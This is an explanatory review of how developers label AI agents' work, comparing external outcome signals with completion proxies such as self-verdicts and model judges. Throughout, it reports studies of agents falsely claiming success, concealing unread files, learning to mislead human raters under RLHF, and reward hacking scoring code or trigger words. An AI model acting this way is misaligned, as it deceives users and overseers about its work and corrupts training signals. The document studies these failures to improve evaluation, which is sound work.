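# External outcomes versus completion signals as ground truth for improving AI agents

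## Outcome signals, completion proxies and how to measure their worth

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database. Developers mostly improve agents by running them on many tasks, marking each attempt as a success or a failure, and then changing the agent so that it succeeds more often. This works well only if the marks are accurate. An arithmetic answer is easy to mark, but when an agent stops after repairing software, handling a refund or looking for security holes, usually nobody knows yet whether the work was any good. The developer has to choose between a quick mark that may be wrong and a better one that arrives later or not at all.

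Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in an open-source library. The agent edits the code, runs the library's tests, which pass, and reports that the bug is gone. A second language model reads the session log and agrees. The programmer is pleased and submits the fix as a pull request, a proposed code change that the library's maintainers can merge or reject. Three weeks later a maintainer rejects it because the patch suppresses the error message without fixing the fault. The attempt now has four favourable labels (from the tests, the agent, the second model and the programmer) and one unfavourable label, from the maintainer.

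The maintainer's decision is an *outcome signal*, a label of success or failure set by a party, system or event outside the agent's control. The other four labels are *completion proxies*, stand-ins for success that are available when the agent stops. An agent's own judgement that it succeeded is its *self-verdict*, and a language model that decides from a record of the work whether an agent succeeded is a *model judge*. *Ground truth* is the label a developer treats as correct when checking other labels or training the agent, so even a bad label can serve as ground truth. A *false success* is a claim of completion that the recorded state of the system contradicts. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) applies this definition to AppWorld, a benchmark of email, calendar and shopping tasks. The agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database, and automatic tests then check what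 changed in the apps.

### What developers do with the labels

In the simplest use of these signals, a developer runs the old and new versions of an agent on similar tasks and compares the two versions by the share of attempts that each signal accepts.

Labels can also decide which past attempts an agent learns from without changing the underlying model. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system in which a model judge marks each finished attempt as a success or a failure without seeing a reference answer. The system then writes short notes containing strategies from the successes and warnings from the failures, and adds the most relevant notes to the agent's instructions for the next task. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, this raised the success rate of an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%.

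Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model itself. It is training that makes behaviour more likely when a higher score, called the reward, follows it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out the common version for language models in four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward, often just 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the spread of rewards in the group. The result is the attempt's *advantage*.
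4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

If three attempts out of eight earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.375, so the three successes are 0.625 above it and the five failures are 0.375 below. If the checker passes all eight or fails all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. As Rad and colleagues point out, this kind of training can only amplify successes that the model already sometimes produces.

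A wrong label does more damage later in this sequence, because an error in a count misleads whoever reads it, while an error in a memory or a reward changes what the agent does next.

### Five questions to ask of a signal

Before anyone measures a signal, its source already gives away a good deal about it.

1. *Who decides?* In the example the agent, a second model, a test suite, a user and a maintainer each produced a label, and only the maintainer had to live with the code afterwards.
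2. *What can they see?* A model judge that reads the session log sees largely what the agent chose to do and write. A maintainer sees the code and knows the rest of the project.
3. *How late does the label come?* Tests take seconds and a maintainer may take weeks, during which the developer may have replaced the agent.
4. *Which attempts does it cover?* *Coverage* is the share of attempts that ever receive an outcome label. The programmer submits only patches that look good, so maintainers never rule on the rest, and the labelled attempts are a skewed sample of the whole.
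5. *Can the agent influence it?* An agent can word its report persuasively, and sometimes it can edit the tests. It has much less hold over an event such as an election that settles a forecast.

### The slope of a signal

The worth of a signal for telling good agents from bad ones comes down to two rates. Let *p* be the share of attempts that truly succeed. Let *a* be the rate at which the signal accepts real successes, and *b* the rate at which it accepts failures. Real successes contribute *ap* to the observed success rate and failures contribute *b*(1 − *p*), so

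observed rate = *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*) = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*p*.

This is a straight line in *p*. Its intercept is *b*, the reading for an agent that never succeeds. Its slope is *J* = *a* − *b*, the signal's *discrimination*. Statisticians call this Youden's index, after W. J. Youden, who proposed it in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. A perfect signal has *J* = 1. At *J* = 0 the signal accepts successes and failures equally often, so its readings carry no information about *p*. If *J* is negative, the signal accepts failures more often than successes.

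Suppose an agent's true success rate rises from 40% to 50%. A signal that accepts everything reads 100% both times. A signal with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1 reads 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 42% before and 50% after, so the ten-point gain appears as eight points.

The shrinkage increases the number of labels the developer needs to detect a gain. A true gain of size *d* moves the observed rate by only *Jd*, and the random scatter in that rate falls with the square root of the number of labels, so the number needed grows roughly as 1/*J*². The last column below gives the number of labelled attempts needed per version of the agent for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 40% to 50% with a standard two-sided test at the 5% level.

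| Signal | *a* | *b* | *J* | Reading at 40% | Reading at 50% | Labels per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 40% | 50% | about 385 |
| Good | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 42% | 50% | about 605 |
| Weak | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 48% | 50% | about 9,800 |
| Strict | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8% | 10% | about 3,200 |
| Accept-all | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% | no number suffices |

The strict signal, which never marks a failure as a success but misses four successes in five, needs about a third as many labels as the weak one at the same *J*, because estimates of rates near zero vary less. The rule is therefore only approximate, which matters for outcome signals because many of them are rarely positive.

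Some completion signals accept every attempt. Two of the agent designs that ran on AppWorld wrote "success" every time they finished, regardless of the outcome, so *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* left them out of its analysis. Such a signal can still have high accuracy. If an agent succeeds on 90% of its tasks, a signal that accepts everything is right 90% of the time but has a *J* of zero. The judge in ReasoningBank agreed with the true labels on 72.7% of attempts at a set of shopping tasks. Since the agent solved about half of those tasks, that accuracy corresponds to a *J* of roughly 0.45, which is useful but far from perfect.

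A developer who knows *a* and *b* can calculate the true rate by subtracting *b* from the observed rate and dividing by *J*. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) treats this correction, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s, as a way to repair scores from model judges. Estimating *a* and *b* requires a calibration set, which is a sample of attempts with trusted labels. When *J* is small, the division magnifies every error in those estimates, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable. It also notes that reusing one calibration set for several models assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on all of them. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a commercial agent that handles transactions in conversation, the judge reported a failure rate of 0% on one batch. No correction could bound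 the true failure rate from that result without independent human labels.

The arithmetic so far favours proxies. Suppose maintainers eventually rule on 5% of 10,000 patches and never err, so the developer gets 500 clean labels. A model judge with a *J* of 0.8 labels all 10,000, which is worth about 10,000 × 0.8², or 6,400, clean labels. The judge's labels are worth more at any *J* above about 0.22, even ignoring the weeks of waiting for rulings and the risk that the 500 are a skewed sample. Accuracy alone is therefore a weak argument for outcome signals. The stronger argument is that *a* and *b* can change once an agent starts to learn from the signal.

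### Errors that an agent can learn to cause

The earlier signal, with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, gives a reading of 42% for an agent that truly succeeds 40% of the time. Suppose training against this signal lowers the agent's true success rate to 35% but makes its reports more convincing, so that the signal now accepts 30% of its failures. The new reading is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 51%. The developer sees a nine-point gain, slightly more than the eight points a real improvement to 50% would have shown with *a* and *b* unchanged.

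Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured a shift of this kind with human judgments as the signal. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a model using automated predictions of human ratings. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid 35 freelancers to judge each answer within three minutes and 10 students to judge each program within ten. After training, approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 points in two question-answering set-ups and by 14.3 points in programming, while correctness barely changed. The rate at which people accepted wrong work, *b*, rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2% on the questions, and from 29.6% to 47.9% on the programs.

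The researchers computed those rates only on items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which items it failed cannot explain the rise. The wrong answers had become more persuasive. The trained models invented statistics, picked quotations that favoured the wrong choice, and wrote tangled programs that failed the full test suite but passed the few tests a student had time to write. Students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so reduced effort does not explain the rise either. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

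Errors with a fixed rate behave quite differently. Subtracting the group average in step 3 of the training loop removes *b* from the reward, and what remains is the true signal scaled by *J*. In the simplified model of Rad and colleagues, the true success rate changes at speed

d*p*/d*t* = *η* (*J*/*σ*) *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where *η* is the size of each training step and *σ* the spread of rewards. If *J* is positive, *p* climbs toward 1 however noisy the checker is, and noise only slows the climb. At *J* = 0 the model drifts, and below zero it unlearns the task. Their experiments on Python programming, with randomly flipped rewards, showed the same change of direction at *J* = 0.

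Training budgets are limited, so slower learning often leads to worse final results. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, cites results from the same experiments with *J* at 0.3. The final score was 16.0 when most errors were wrongly rejected successes and 14.6 when most were wrongly accepted failures, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. Tolerance also varies by model. Flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by only about four points, while a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%.

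Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on long sums of decimal numbers, where the true answer is always known, using checkers whose mistakes depended on what the model wrote. One checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", and another accepted any that contained "python". The model trained with the first checker put "Certainly" at the start of mostly sound reasoning and stopped improving at 64.3% correct, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an error-free checker. The model trained with the second learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number as its "output", and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger word brought and how often the model had used it before training. Checkers that wrongly rejected correct answers did less harm. When a checker rejected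 correct answers written in English, models learned to answer in Chinese.

The overall error rate at the start did not predict these results. A checker that rarely erred before training could still ruin the model, because the model learned to produce the cases where the checker erred, and those cases became common. A developer who measures *a* and *b* only once, on the untrained agent, may therefore approve a signal that fails later.

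For an error to do this, the model must also be able to produce outputs that benefit from it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families using test suites that passed some wrong programs. On average, the suites still distinguished right programs from wrong ones, and the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow with training. Still, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs.

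Memory systems show the same divide. Ouyang and colleagues replaced their judge with simulated ones that gave the true label 70%, 80% or 90% of the time and flipped it at random otherwise. The agent's success rate hardly differed among them, and was best with entirely true labels. Random errors like these do less harm than systematic ones. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied agents that grade their own memories, where the grading errors come from the same misunderstandings as the wrong answers. An agent that misreads a kind of question gives its wrong answer a high grade, retrieves it when a similar question comes up, trusts it because of the grade, and stores another wrong answer beside it. Grading by a stronger model, or by one from a different family, did not fix this in their tests, because those models tended to misgrade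 the same memories. They argue that a second signal can correct the first only if its errors are independent of the first one's. Self-graded memory was still better than none on BIRD, a benchmark of database questions, where the agent got 54.0% right with it and 52.4% with no memory. A version that marked down the inflated grades reached 56.9%.

A developer can respond by making the judge stricter. *AgentStream* (2026), which tests agents that learn over a stream of tasks, includes a judge prompt warning that "a false success is more harmful than a false failure", because memory amplifies the false success in later behaviour. Stricter judging lowers *b* and usually lowers *a* somewhat too, but it does not make the judge's remaining errors independent of the agent's.

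### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The general problem is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes an existing division of the law into four variants. In the *regressional* variant, picking the highest scorers also picks the luckiest. In the *extremal* variant, a link between score and quality breaks down at scores beyond the range where anyone checked it. In the *causal* variant, people try to raise the score in a way that doesn't affect quality, and in the *adversarial* variant, someone who stands to gain manipulates the measure deliberately. In machine learning, raising the score without achieving what the developers wanted it to measure is called *reward hacking*. The evaluation group METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*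 (2025) that leading models got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the task set-up, even though they disavowed such methods when asked. Models can also reward hack without any awareness that they are doing something unwanted. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which a reward model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on it learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used their outputs to train further models, which picked up the habit too.

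### Outside labels can be wrong too

An outcome signal has its own *a* and *b*, and neither is perfect. A maintainer may reject a sound patch because the project is about to drop that feature. A company may dismiss a real flaw during triage, when it decides whether a security report is valid and needs action. Even answer keys that people prepare without time pressure contain mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite audits that found wrong reference solutions for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, and errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large set of human judgements on mathematical reasoning. An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from a correct label if the attempt succeeded by luck. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) gathers several warnings that agents record such accidental successes in the notes they write for themselves.

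Having someone else judge the work doesn't guarantee a reliable signal either. The freelancers and students in the study by Wen and colleagues were outsiders with a financial incentive to answer correctly, but the models still swayed them because they had only a few minutes and relied heavily on what the model showed them. If a maintainer rejects one good patch in five for reasons unrelated to the agent, the developer has to collect more labels, whereas a maintainer who merges any patch with a long, confident description has a habit the agent can exploit.

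## Agents' claims of success checked against system records

When an airline's AI agent tells a customer that it has refunded $686, the airline can check its payment records for the refund. Such records are among the easiest outcome signals to collect. They exist when the agent stops, they cover every attempt, and persuasive wording doesn't alter them. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani used two benchmarks that grade agents against such records to count how often agents claimed success after failing.

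### How the benchmarks read success from a database

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates customer service at an airline, an online retailer and a telecom company. One language model plays the agent, which has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. A second model plays the customer. In the airline and retail domains, only the agent has tools. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with the one the task calls for and checks that the agent told the customer certain facts. An attempt succeeds only if it passes both checks (*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, 2026). In the telecom domain, the simulated customer also has 30 tools for using a mock phone, such as switching airplane mode off or reading the status bar. The program checks conditions in the final state, such as whether the phone has service.

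AppWorld's agents write code that operates imitations of nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Venmo and Spotify. A typical task takes about 50 lines of code, according to *ProST* (2025). When the agent finishes, the apps' databases must satisfy a list of conditions that people wrote for that task.

Both benchmarks depend on someone working out the correct final state in advance. A company with a live agent has no such state to compare against. It can check its database to see whether a refund the agent announced exists, but not whether the customer was entitled to one.

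### Failures that agents reported as successes

Advani took 9,876 conversations from the public tau2-bench leaderboard, covering eight model families such as Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark had marked 1,730 of them as failures. Advani sorted these by searching the agent's last message for phrases that claimed completion ("successfully", "has been", "all set") and phrases that admitted failure or handed the user over ("I cannot", "transferring you to a human"). Advani classed the 616 failures with only completion phrases as false successes and the 753 with only admissions or hand-overs as honest failures. The other 361 had both kinds of phrase or neither. A person also labeled 200 of the sorted failures, and those labels agreed with the phrase matching 91.5% of the time.

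AppWorld's agents record their own verdicts, so identifying their claims of success required no phrase matching. The two agent designs that didn't always write "success" had 1,879 failed attempts with an explicit verdict, and they wrote "success" in 1,425 of them.

The headline percentages are shares of failures, so the table also gives each count as a share of all attempts, calculated from the published figures.

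| Setting | Attempts | Failures | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 48% | about 11% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| AppWorld, two designs, attempts with a verdict | 2,468 | 1,879 | 75.8% | 58% |

The AppWorld counts are complete enough to measure how well agents' own verdicts separate successes from failures. The agents claimed success on every task they succeeded at and on 75.8% of the tasks they failed, which gives a *J* of about 0.24. Their claims of success were right only 29% of the time. These agents ran on models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the figure doesn't show how often current agents are right.

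On tau2-bench, the share of failures that ended in a false claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Its reasoning mostly consisted of arguments that the requested action should have worked, with no check of whether it had. On AppWorld, the share fell from 88% on the easiest tasks to 70% on the hardest.

Advani hypothesizes that telecom stands out because customers can see that their phones still have no signal. This is only a hypothesis because the 3% rests on 15 cases in the only domain of its kind. The phrase lists used to sort failures also fit refunds and bookings better than phone repairs, although they left about the same share of failures unsorted in telecom as in airline. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a telecom run without a simulated customer, where the agent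 controlled everything. The task required a connection of at least 200 megabits per second. The agent measured 27.5 and declared the task done, and the program running the agent stopped.

A failed tau2-bench conversation that ends with "your order has been cancelled" may not contain a false claim. The agent may have cancelled that order but forgotten a second one, or left out a fact the customer needed. The hand check covered how each conversation ended, so it doesn't establish how many claims were literally untrue. The AppWorld labels avoid this problem because each verdict covers the whole task, so a failing test directly contradicts a verdict of success.

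### What misled the model judges

A developer without an answer key might use a model judge. Advani gave about 300 tau2-bench conversations to five judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judge gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, along with a confidence level. Advani tested the judges with five prompts. One supplied the full transcript, one left out the agent's last message, one added a checklist, one left out all the agent's prose but kept the tool records, and one had the judge review the conversation turn by turn.

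Advani converted the answers into suspicion scores and summarized them with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike *J*, which describes a signal at one cut-off, AUROC covers every cut-off.

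The best result from any combination of judge and prompt was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the last message removed. Three of the judges also received the benchmark's specification, including the list of expected actions, and none scored above 0.632.

Confident closing language accounts for part of this. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges gave conversations with phrases claiming success suspicion scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower than conversations with admissions of failure, regardless of the actual outcome. When Advani compared false successes with honest failures, AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30, meaning that in most pairs the judge was more suspicious of the agent that admitted failing. Using such scores as a reward would encourage agents to leave out the admission.

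Four of the five judges scored between 0.52 and 0.56 without the closing message, so the message can't be the whole explanation. They evidently also struggled to tell from the tool records whether the agent had made the right changes. Those four judges date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result doesn't show how well a newer judge would do.

The best AppWorld result, 0.54, is weaker evidence than it looks because the test set held 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, but no real successes. A judge that recognized all 200 failures with equal confidence would have scored 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores, from 0.27 to 0.37, are stronger evidence because it rated the false successes as more complete than the honest failures, even though AppWorld's agents write no closing message. Advani attributes this to the judges taking long, varied sequences of app calls as evidence of work done.

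### A cheap detector trained on recorded outcomes

Advani used the same records to train much simpler programs, standard classifiers, to separate false successes from real ones. Their input was the words and word pairs in each tau2-bench conversation, with rarer ones given more weight. On tasks absent from the training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. On AppWorld, the input was sequences of app calls instead of words, and AUROC was 0.95.

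If reviewers have time to look at one conversation in ten, they will find 72% of the false successes when the detector picks the conversations, compared with 13% when the best judge does. Half of the detector's picks are false alarms. The detector takes about a millisecond per conversation, while a judge takes about four seconds.

Outcome labels can be used this way even if they arrive late. A company can wait until it knows which past refunds went through, train a detector on the conversations about them, and apply it to new conversations as they end. The detector needs upkeep, though. One trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored only 0.69, and needed 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain to get back to 0.83. A detector trained on conversations from 2024 scored 0.73 on newer ones. Agents trained against the detector could presumably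 learn to avoid the wording it flags.

Phrase matching also gave the tau2-bench detector some help, because each false success had to contain a claim phrase and no admission of failure, while the real successes were not filtered this way. To test how much this mattered, Advani hid the 30 most informative terms, which lowered AUROC by 0.001. A detector that never saw the closing message still reached 0.92. Both results come from an easier test in which training and test conversations could share tasks. The 0.95 on AppWorld is a narrower result than the 0.83, because it too comes only from failures. That detector predicts whether a failed agent will claim success, which is of little use to someone who doesn't yet know that the agent failed.

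### Claims about work that newer agents skipped

A claim such as "I read all the files" can be checked without an answer key because the agent's tool-use log shows which files it opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) used this check in five file-review tasks, including auditing a billing service for security holes and vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The prompts asked agents to describe the scope of their review and did not pressure them to exaggerate. All the files fit within every model's context window. The study tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, and ran the commercial models in their makers' own command-line products.

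A file counted as read if at least one line unique to it reached the model. Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Agents explicitly claimed to have finished in 52.8% of these 774 incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and disclosed it in only 19.6%. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading, through either a false claim or silence, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Misleading reviews made up 55% of all runs.

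The researchers had planted defects in the files, so they could count how many the agents missed. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their readers knew that somebody still had to check the rest. An honest report therefore doesn't indicate better work, and a developer who rewarded only thoroughness would penalize the agents that admitted gaps.

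In another 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to subagents or forbade them from doing so. Delegation led to more complete reviews, but when a review remained incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports, depending on the model, still did not disclose it.

A language model classified these reports too, but it was given the list of untouched files and only had to decide what each report claimed, which is much easier than deciding from a transcript whether a task succeeded. The rates are not a reliable guide to ordinary work, because there were only five tasks and the researchers developed them mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. Simpler collections of files had not reliably produced the behaviour.

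Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports how often, during training, a model's final account of its work contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of training tasks, the rate was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6, between 0.16% and 0.30% for more recent models, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are far lower than those in Smyth and colleagues' file-review study, mainly because the two measure different things. Anthropic counts contradictions among all training episodes and deliberately flags only clear-cut cases, while the file-review study used tasks that tempt agents to skip work and counted silence as misleading.

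OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two of the company's models on tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work on coding tasks four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When the search tool was unavailable, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra not to say so. Both companies tested their own models, and both report improvement.

It is less certain why agents do this. Smyth and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards the appearance of completion. They cite OpenAI's explanation that its earlier o3 model made false claims because graders favoured attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

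### Reports made while the work is under way

Many programs that run agents let the model's own signals help decide when to stop, so a wrong report can end a task early. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding one instruction to tau2-bench, which required the agent to end every message to the customer with a tag for one of four stages: gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. The researchers determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the benchmark and reading its state.

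On the telecom tasks, four of the eleven models that ran the full set usually left out the tag reporting their current stage. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 included it, and their tags were correct more than 90% of the time before they acted, only 6 to 12% of the time mid-task, and 87 to 89% of the time after they finished. Mid-task errors mostly understated progress. Across the five models with the worst mid-task accuracy, 82 to 90% of the wrong tags gave a stage the agent had already left, and the rest reported completion too early.

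Newer models instead tended to report finished tasks as unfinished. GPT-6 Astra tagged every mid-task message correctly once the researchers had removed stray formatting around its replies, but it recognized completion only 48% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also tended to miss completion. This may be partly due to how models interpret "completed", since the errors were common in tasks that ended with a transfer to a human, where the agent's part is over but the customer's problem remains.

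A second experiment used scripted tasks in which the researchers controlled the history. When they took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false reports of completion across nine models rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, even though the true state of the task was the same in both versions. Some of those reports may have referred only to the model's own share of the work.

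In a trial with eight models, agents completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks when they had to report their stage in tags that determined when a run stopped than when the program stopped once the agent made no further tool calls. Missing tags ended 22.7% of the tagged runs, and premature claims of completion ended 1.6%. The tagged agents also had extra instructions to follow, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the stopping rule.

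### Right end state, wrong procedure

An agent can leave the database in the correct state even if it skipped an identity check or told the customer about a rule that doesn't exist. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this *corrupt success* in *Beyond Task Completion*. They ran three models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. GPT-5 read each transcript alongside the company policy and the expected solution. It judged whether the agent had followed the policy, described the policy accurately, done what it claimed to have done, reported data correctly, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. An attempt that τ-bench had scored as a success still counted as one only if it passed all six checks.

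| Model | Retail, end state only | Retail, all checks | Airline, end state only | Airline, all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the recorded successes, depending on the model and domain, involved at least one violation. The models' ranking also changed in retail, where Mistral's model beat Kimi's by end state but lost to it when procedure was also counted. A developer who trained on the database check alone would have given full reward to the attempts with violations.

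However, "corrupt" covers a wide range of faults, and the checks do not distinguish among them. In the airline domain, 24% to 35% of the errors were actions that broke policy. Most of the others were misstatements, such as invented flight details or wrong refund sums. The researchers read all 131 airline cases that the judge had flagged and confirmed 94 to 95% of them, rejecting some where the agent had only worded a rule differently. They did not check every success that the judge had passed, so the number of missed violations is unknown. GPT-5 graded its own conversations as well as those of its competitors.

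These results show that the end state is an incomplete measure of good work, but they don't make the agent's claims more reliable. Checking the end state catches false successes but misses corrupt ones, where the end state is right, so a developer who cares about both needs a second check on how the agent did the work. Part of that check can also be automated. If identity checks are logged, a missing one is as easy to detect as a missing refund. A reader still has to judge whether the agent explained the refund rules correctly.

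The benchmarks' own checks are also sometimes wrong. Cao and colleagues found tasks with a legitimate solution that the task writers had overlooked. The database comparison rejected this solution, although a check on the text accepted it. The simulated customers also make errors. Barres and colleagues put the retail customer's error rate at 40%, with critical errors at 12%. The rates for the telecom customer, whose behavior is constrained by the mock phone, were 16% and 6%. In some of the conversations that Cao and colleagues read, the customer approved an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got to carry it out. Some of these attempts passed by accident.

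## Agents improved on their own verdicts and on outside results

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested what happens when an agent's claims of success decide which of its changes survive. They gave one agent the same job under three evaluators that differed only in what they could see.

The agent had to increase sign-ups on a small website. It could edit the landing page, the marketing text and the registration steps. After each change, a program checked whether the site had a clear call to action and measured the page size, the number of registration steps and the length of the text. A weighted formula turned these into a probability of signing up, and the program counted how many of a fixed group of simulated customers signed up. It reused the same random numbers throughout a run, so only changes to the site could change the count.

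The simulator and its stored results were on a separate network with no route to the agent's. Before each run, Park and Choi placed a secret string beside the results and confirmed that it could not be fetched from the agent's side. They also searched the agent's output for the string after every change and never found it.

A run lasted six cycles. In each one the agent proposed a change and a gate decided whether to keep it. After a rejection, the site went back to its last accepted version. There were three gates:

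- *Self-verdict.* The gate accepted any real edit for which the agent gave a reason.
- *Model judge.* A stronger model read the agent's summary, the full text of the files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt demanded evidence, made rejection the default and warned that decorative additions can bloat a page and reduce sign-ups.
- *Measured result.* The gate accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose, and the agent then saw the numbers.

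### What each gate kept

Three runs per gate gave 54 cycles. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but sign-ups stayed level or fell in 56% of them. The first change in every run helped, because the starting page had obvious faults. About a third of the 45 later changes helped.

| Gate | Changes accepted per run | Improvements accepted | Other changes accepted | *J* | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
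|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-verdict | 6.0 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Model judge | 3.0 | 63% | 40% | 0.23 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured result | 2.7 | 100% | 0% | 1 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The sign-up counts are averages over three runs, which started from an average of 33.3.

In one self-verdict run, sign-ups began at 33. The agent removed two steps that delayed registration, and the count rose to 47. A new headline and a clear call to action raised it to 95, and removing a verification step raised it to 104. The agent then added evidence of other customers' approval above the sign-up button (6 fewer sign-ups), an email field on the landing page (1 fewer), and a named testimonial (6 fewer). It said each addition would help, and the gate accepted all three. The run ended at 91 sign-ups, and the agent's own record listed six improvements.

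The judge avoided some of this damage but made mistakes in both directions. It accepted a redesigned top section with a list of benefits, which lost 23 sign-ups because it made the page heavier. It also rejected two rewrites that would have gained 15 and 16 sign-ups, over possible broken links. Its reasons were sensible, and most web designers might have agreed with them. The judge could work out a page's size from the files, but not how much that size mattered to these customers.

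The judge was arguably right in one of its rejections. The agent had removed the step that verified a customer's email address, which raised sign-ups by 7, and the judge objected that this would only inflate the number of unverified accounts. The measured-result gate would have rewarded the change because the simulator counted only sign-ups. Treating the judge's verdict as correct raises its *J* from 0.23 to about 0.35. One case makes this much difference because *J* was calculated from only 18 changes, eight of which were improvements.

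Park and Choi also ran a control task in which anyone could check success by reading the site. The site had to contain a form, an email field and a submit button, have exactly three registration steps, and use between 40 and 80 words of text. All the evaluators received these requirements. The same judge now made no errors, accepting every change that met another requirement and rejecting the rest. The self-verdict gate still accepted every change, although half of them achieved nothing.

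Another variant tested whether the measured-result gate did better because it showed the agent the numbers. When the agent was told only whether the gate had accepted its change, the final average was 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full feedback. The benefit seems to have come mainly from keeping good changes and undoing bad ones.

### How much the experiment can support

This pilot used one agent model, one open-ended task and three runs per gate. The three measured-result runs ended at 130, 117 and 92 sign-ups, and the self-verdict run described earlier ended at 91, so the ranking of the gates by final sign-ups could change with more runs. The measured-result gate accepts only changes that raise sign-ups, so its error rate of zero and the fact that sign-ups never fell during its runs follow from that rule and are not findings.

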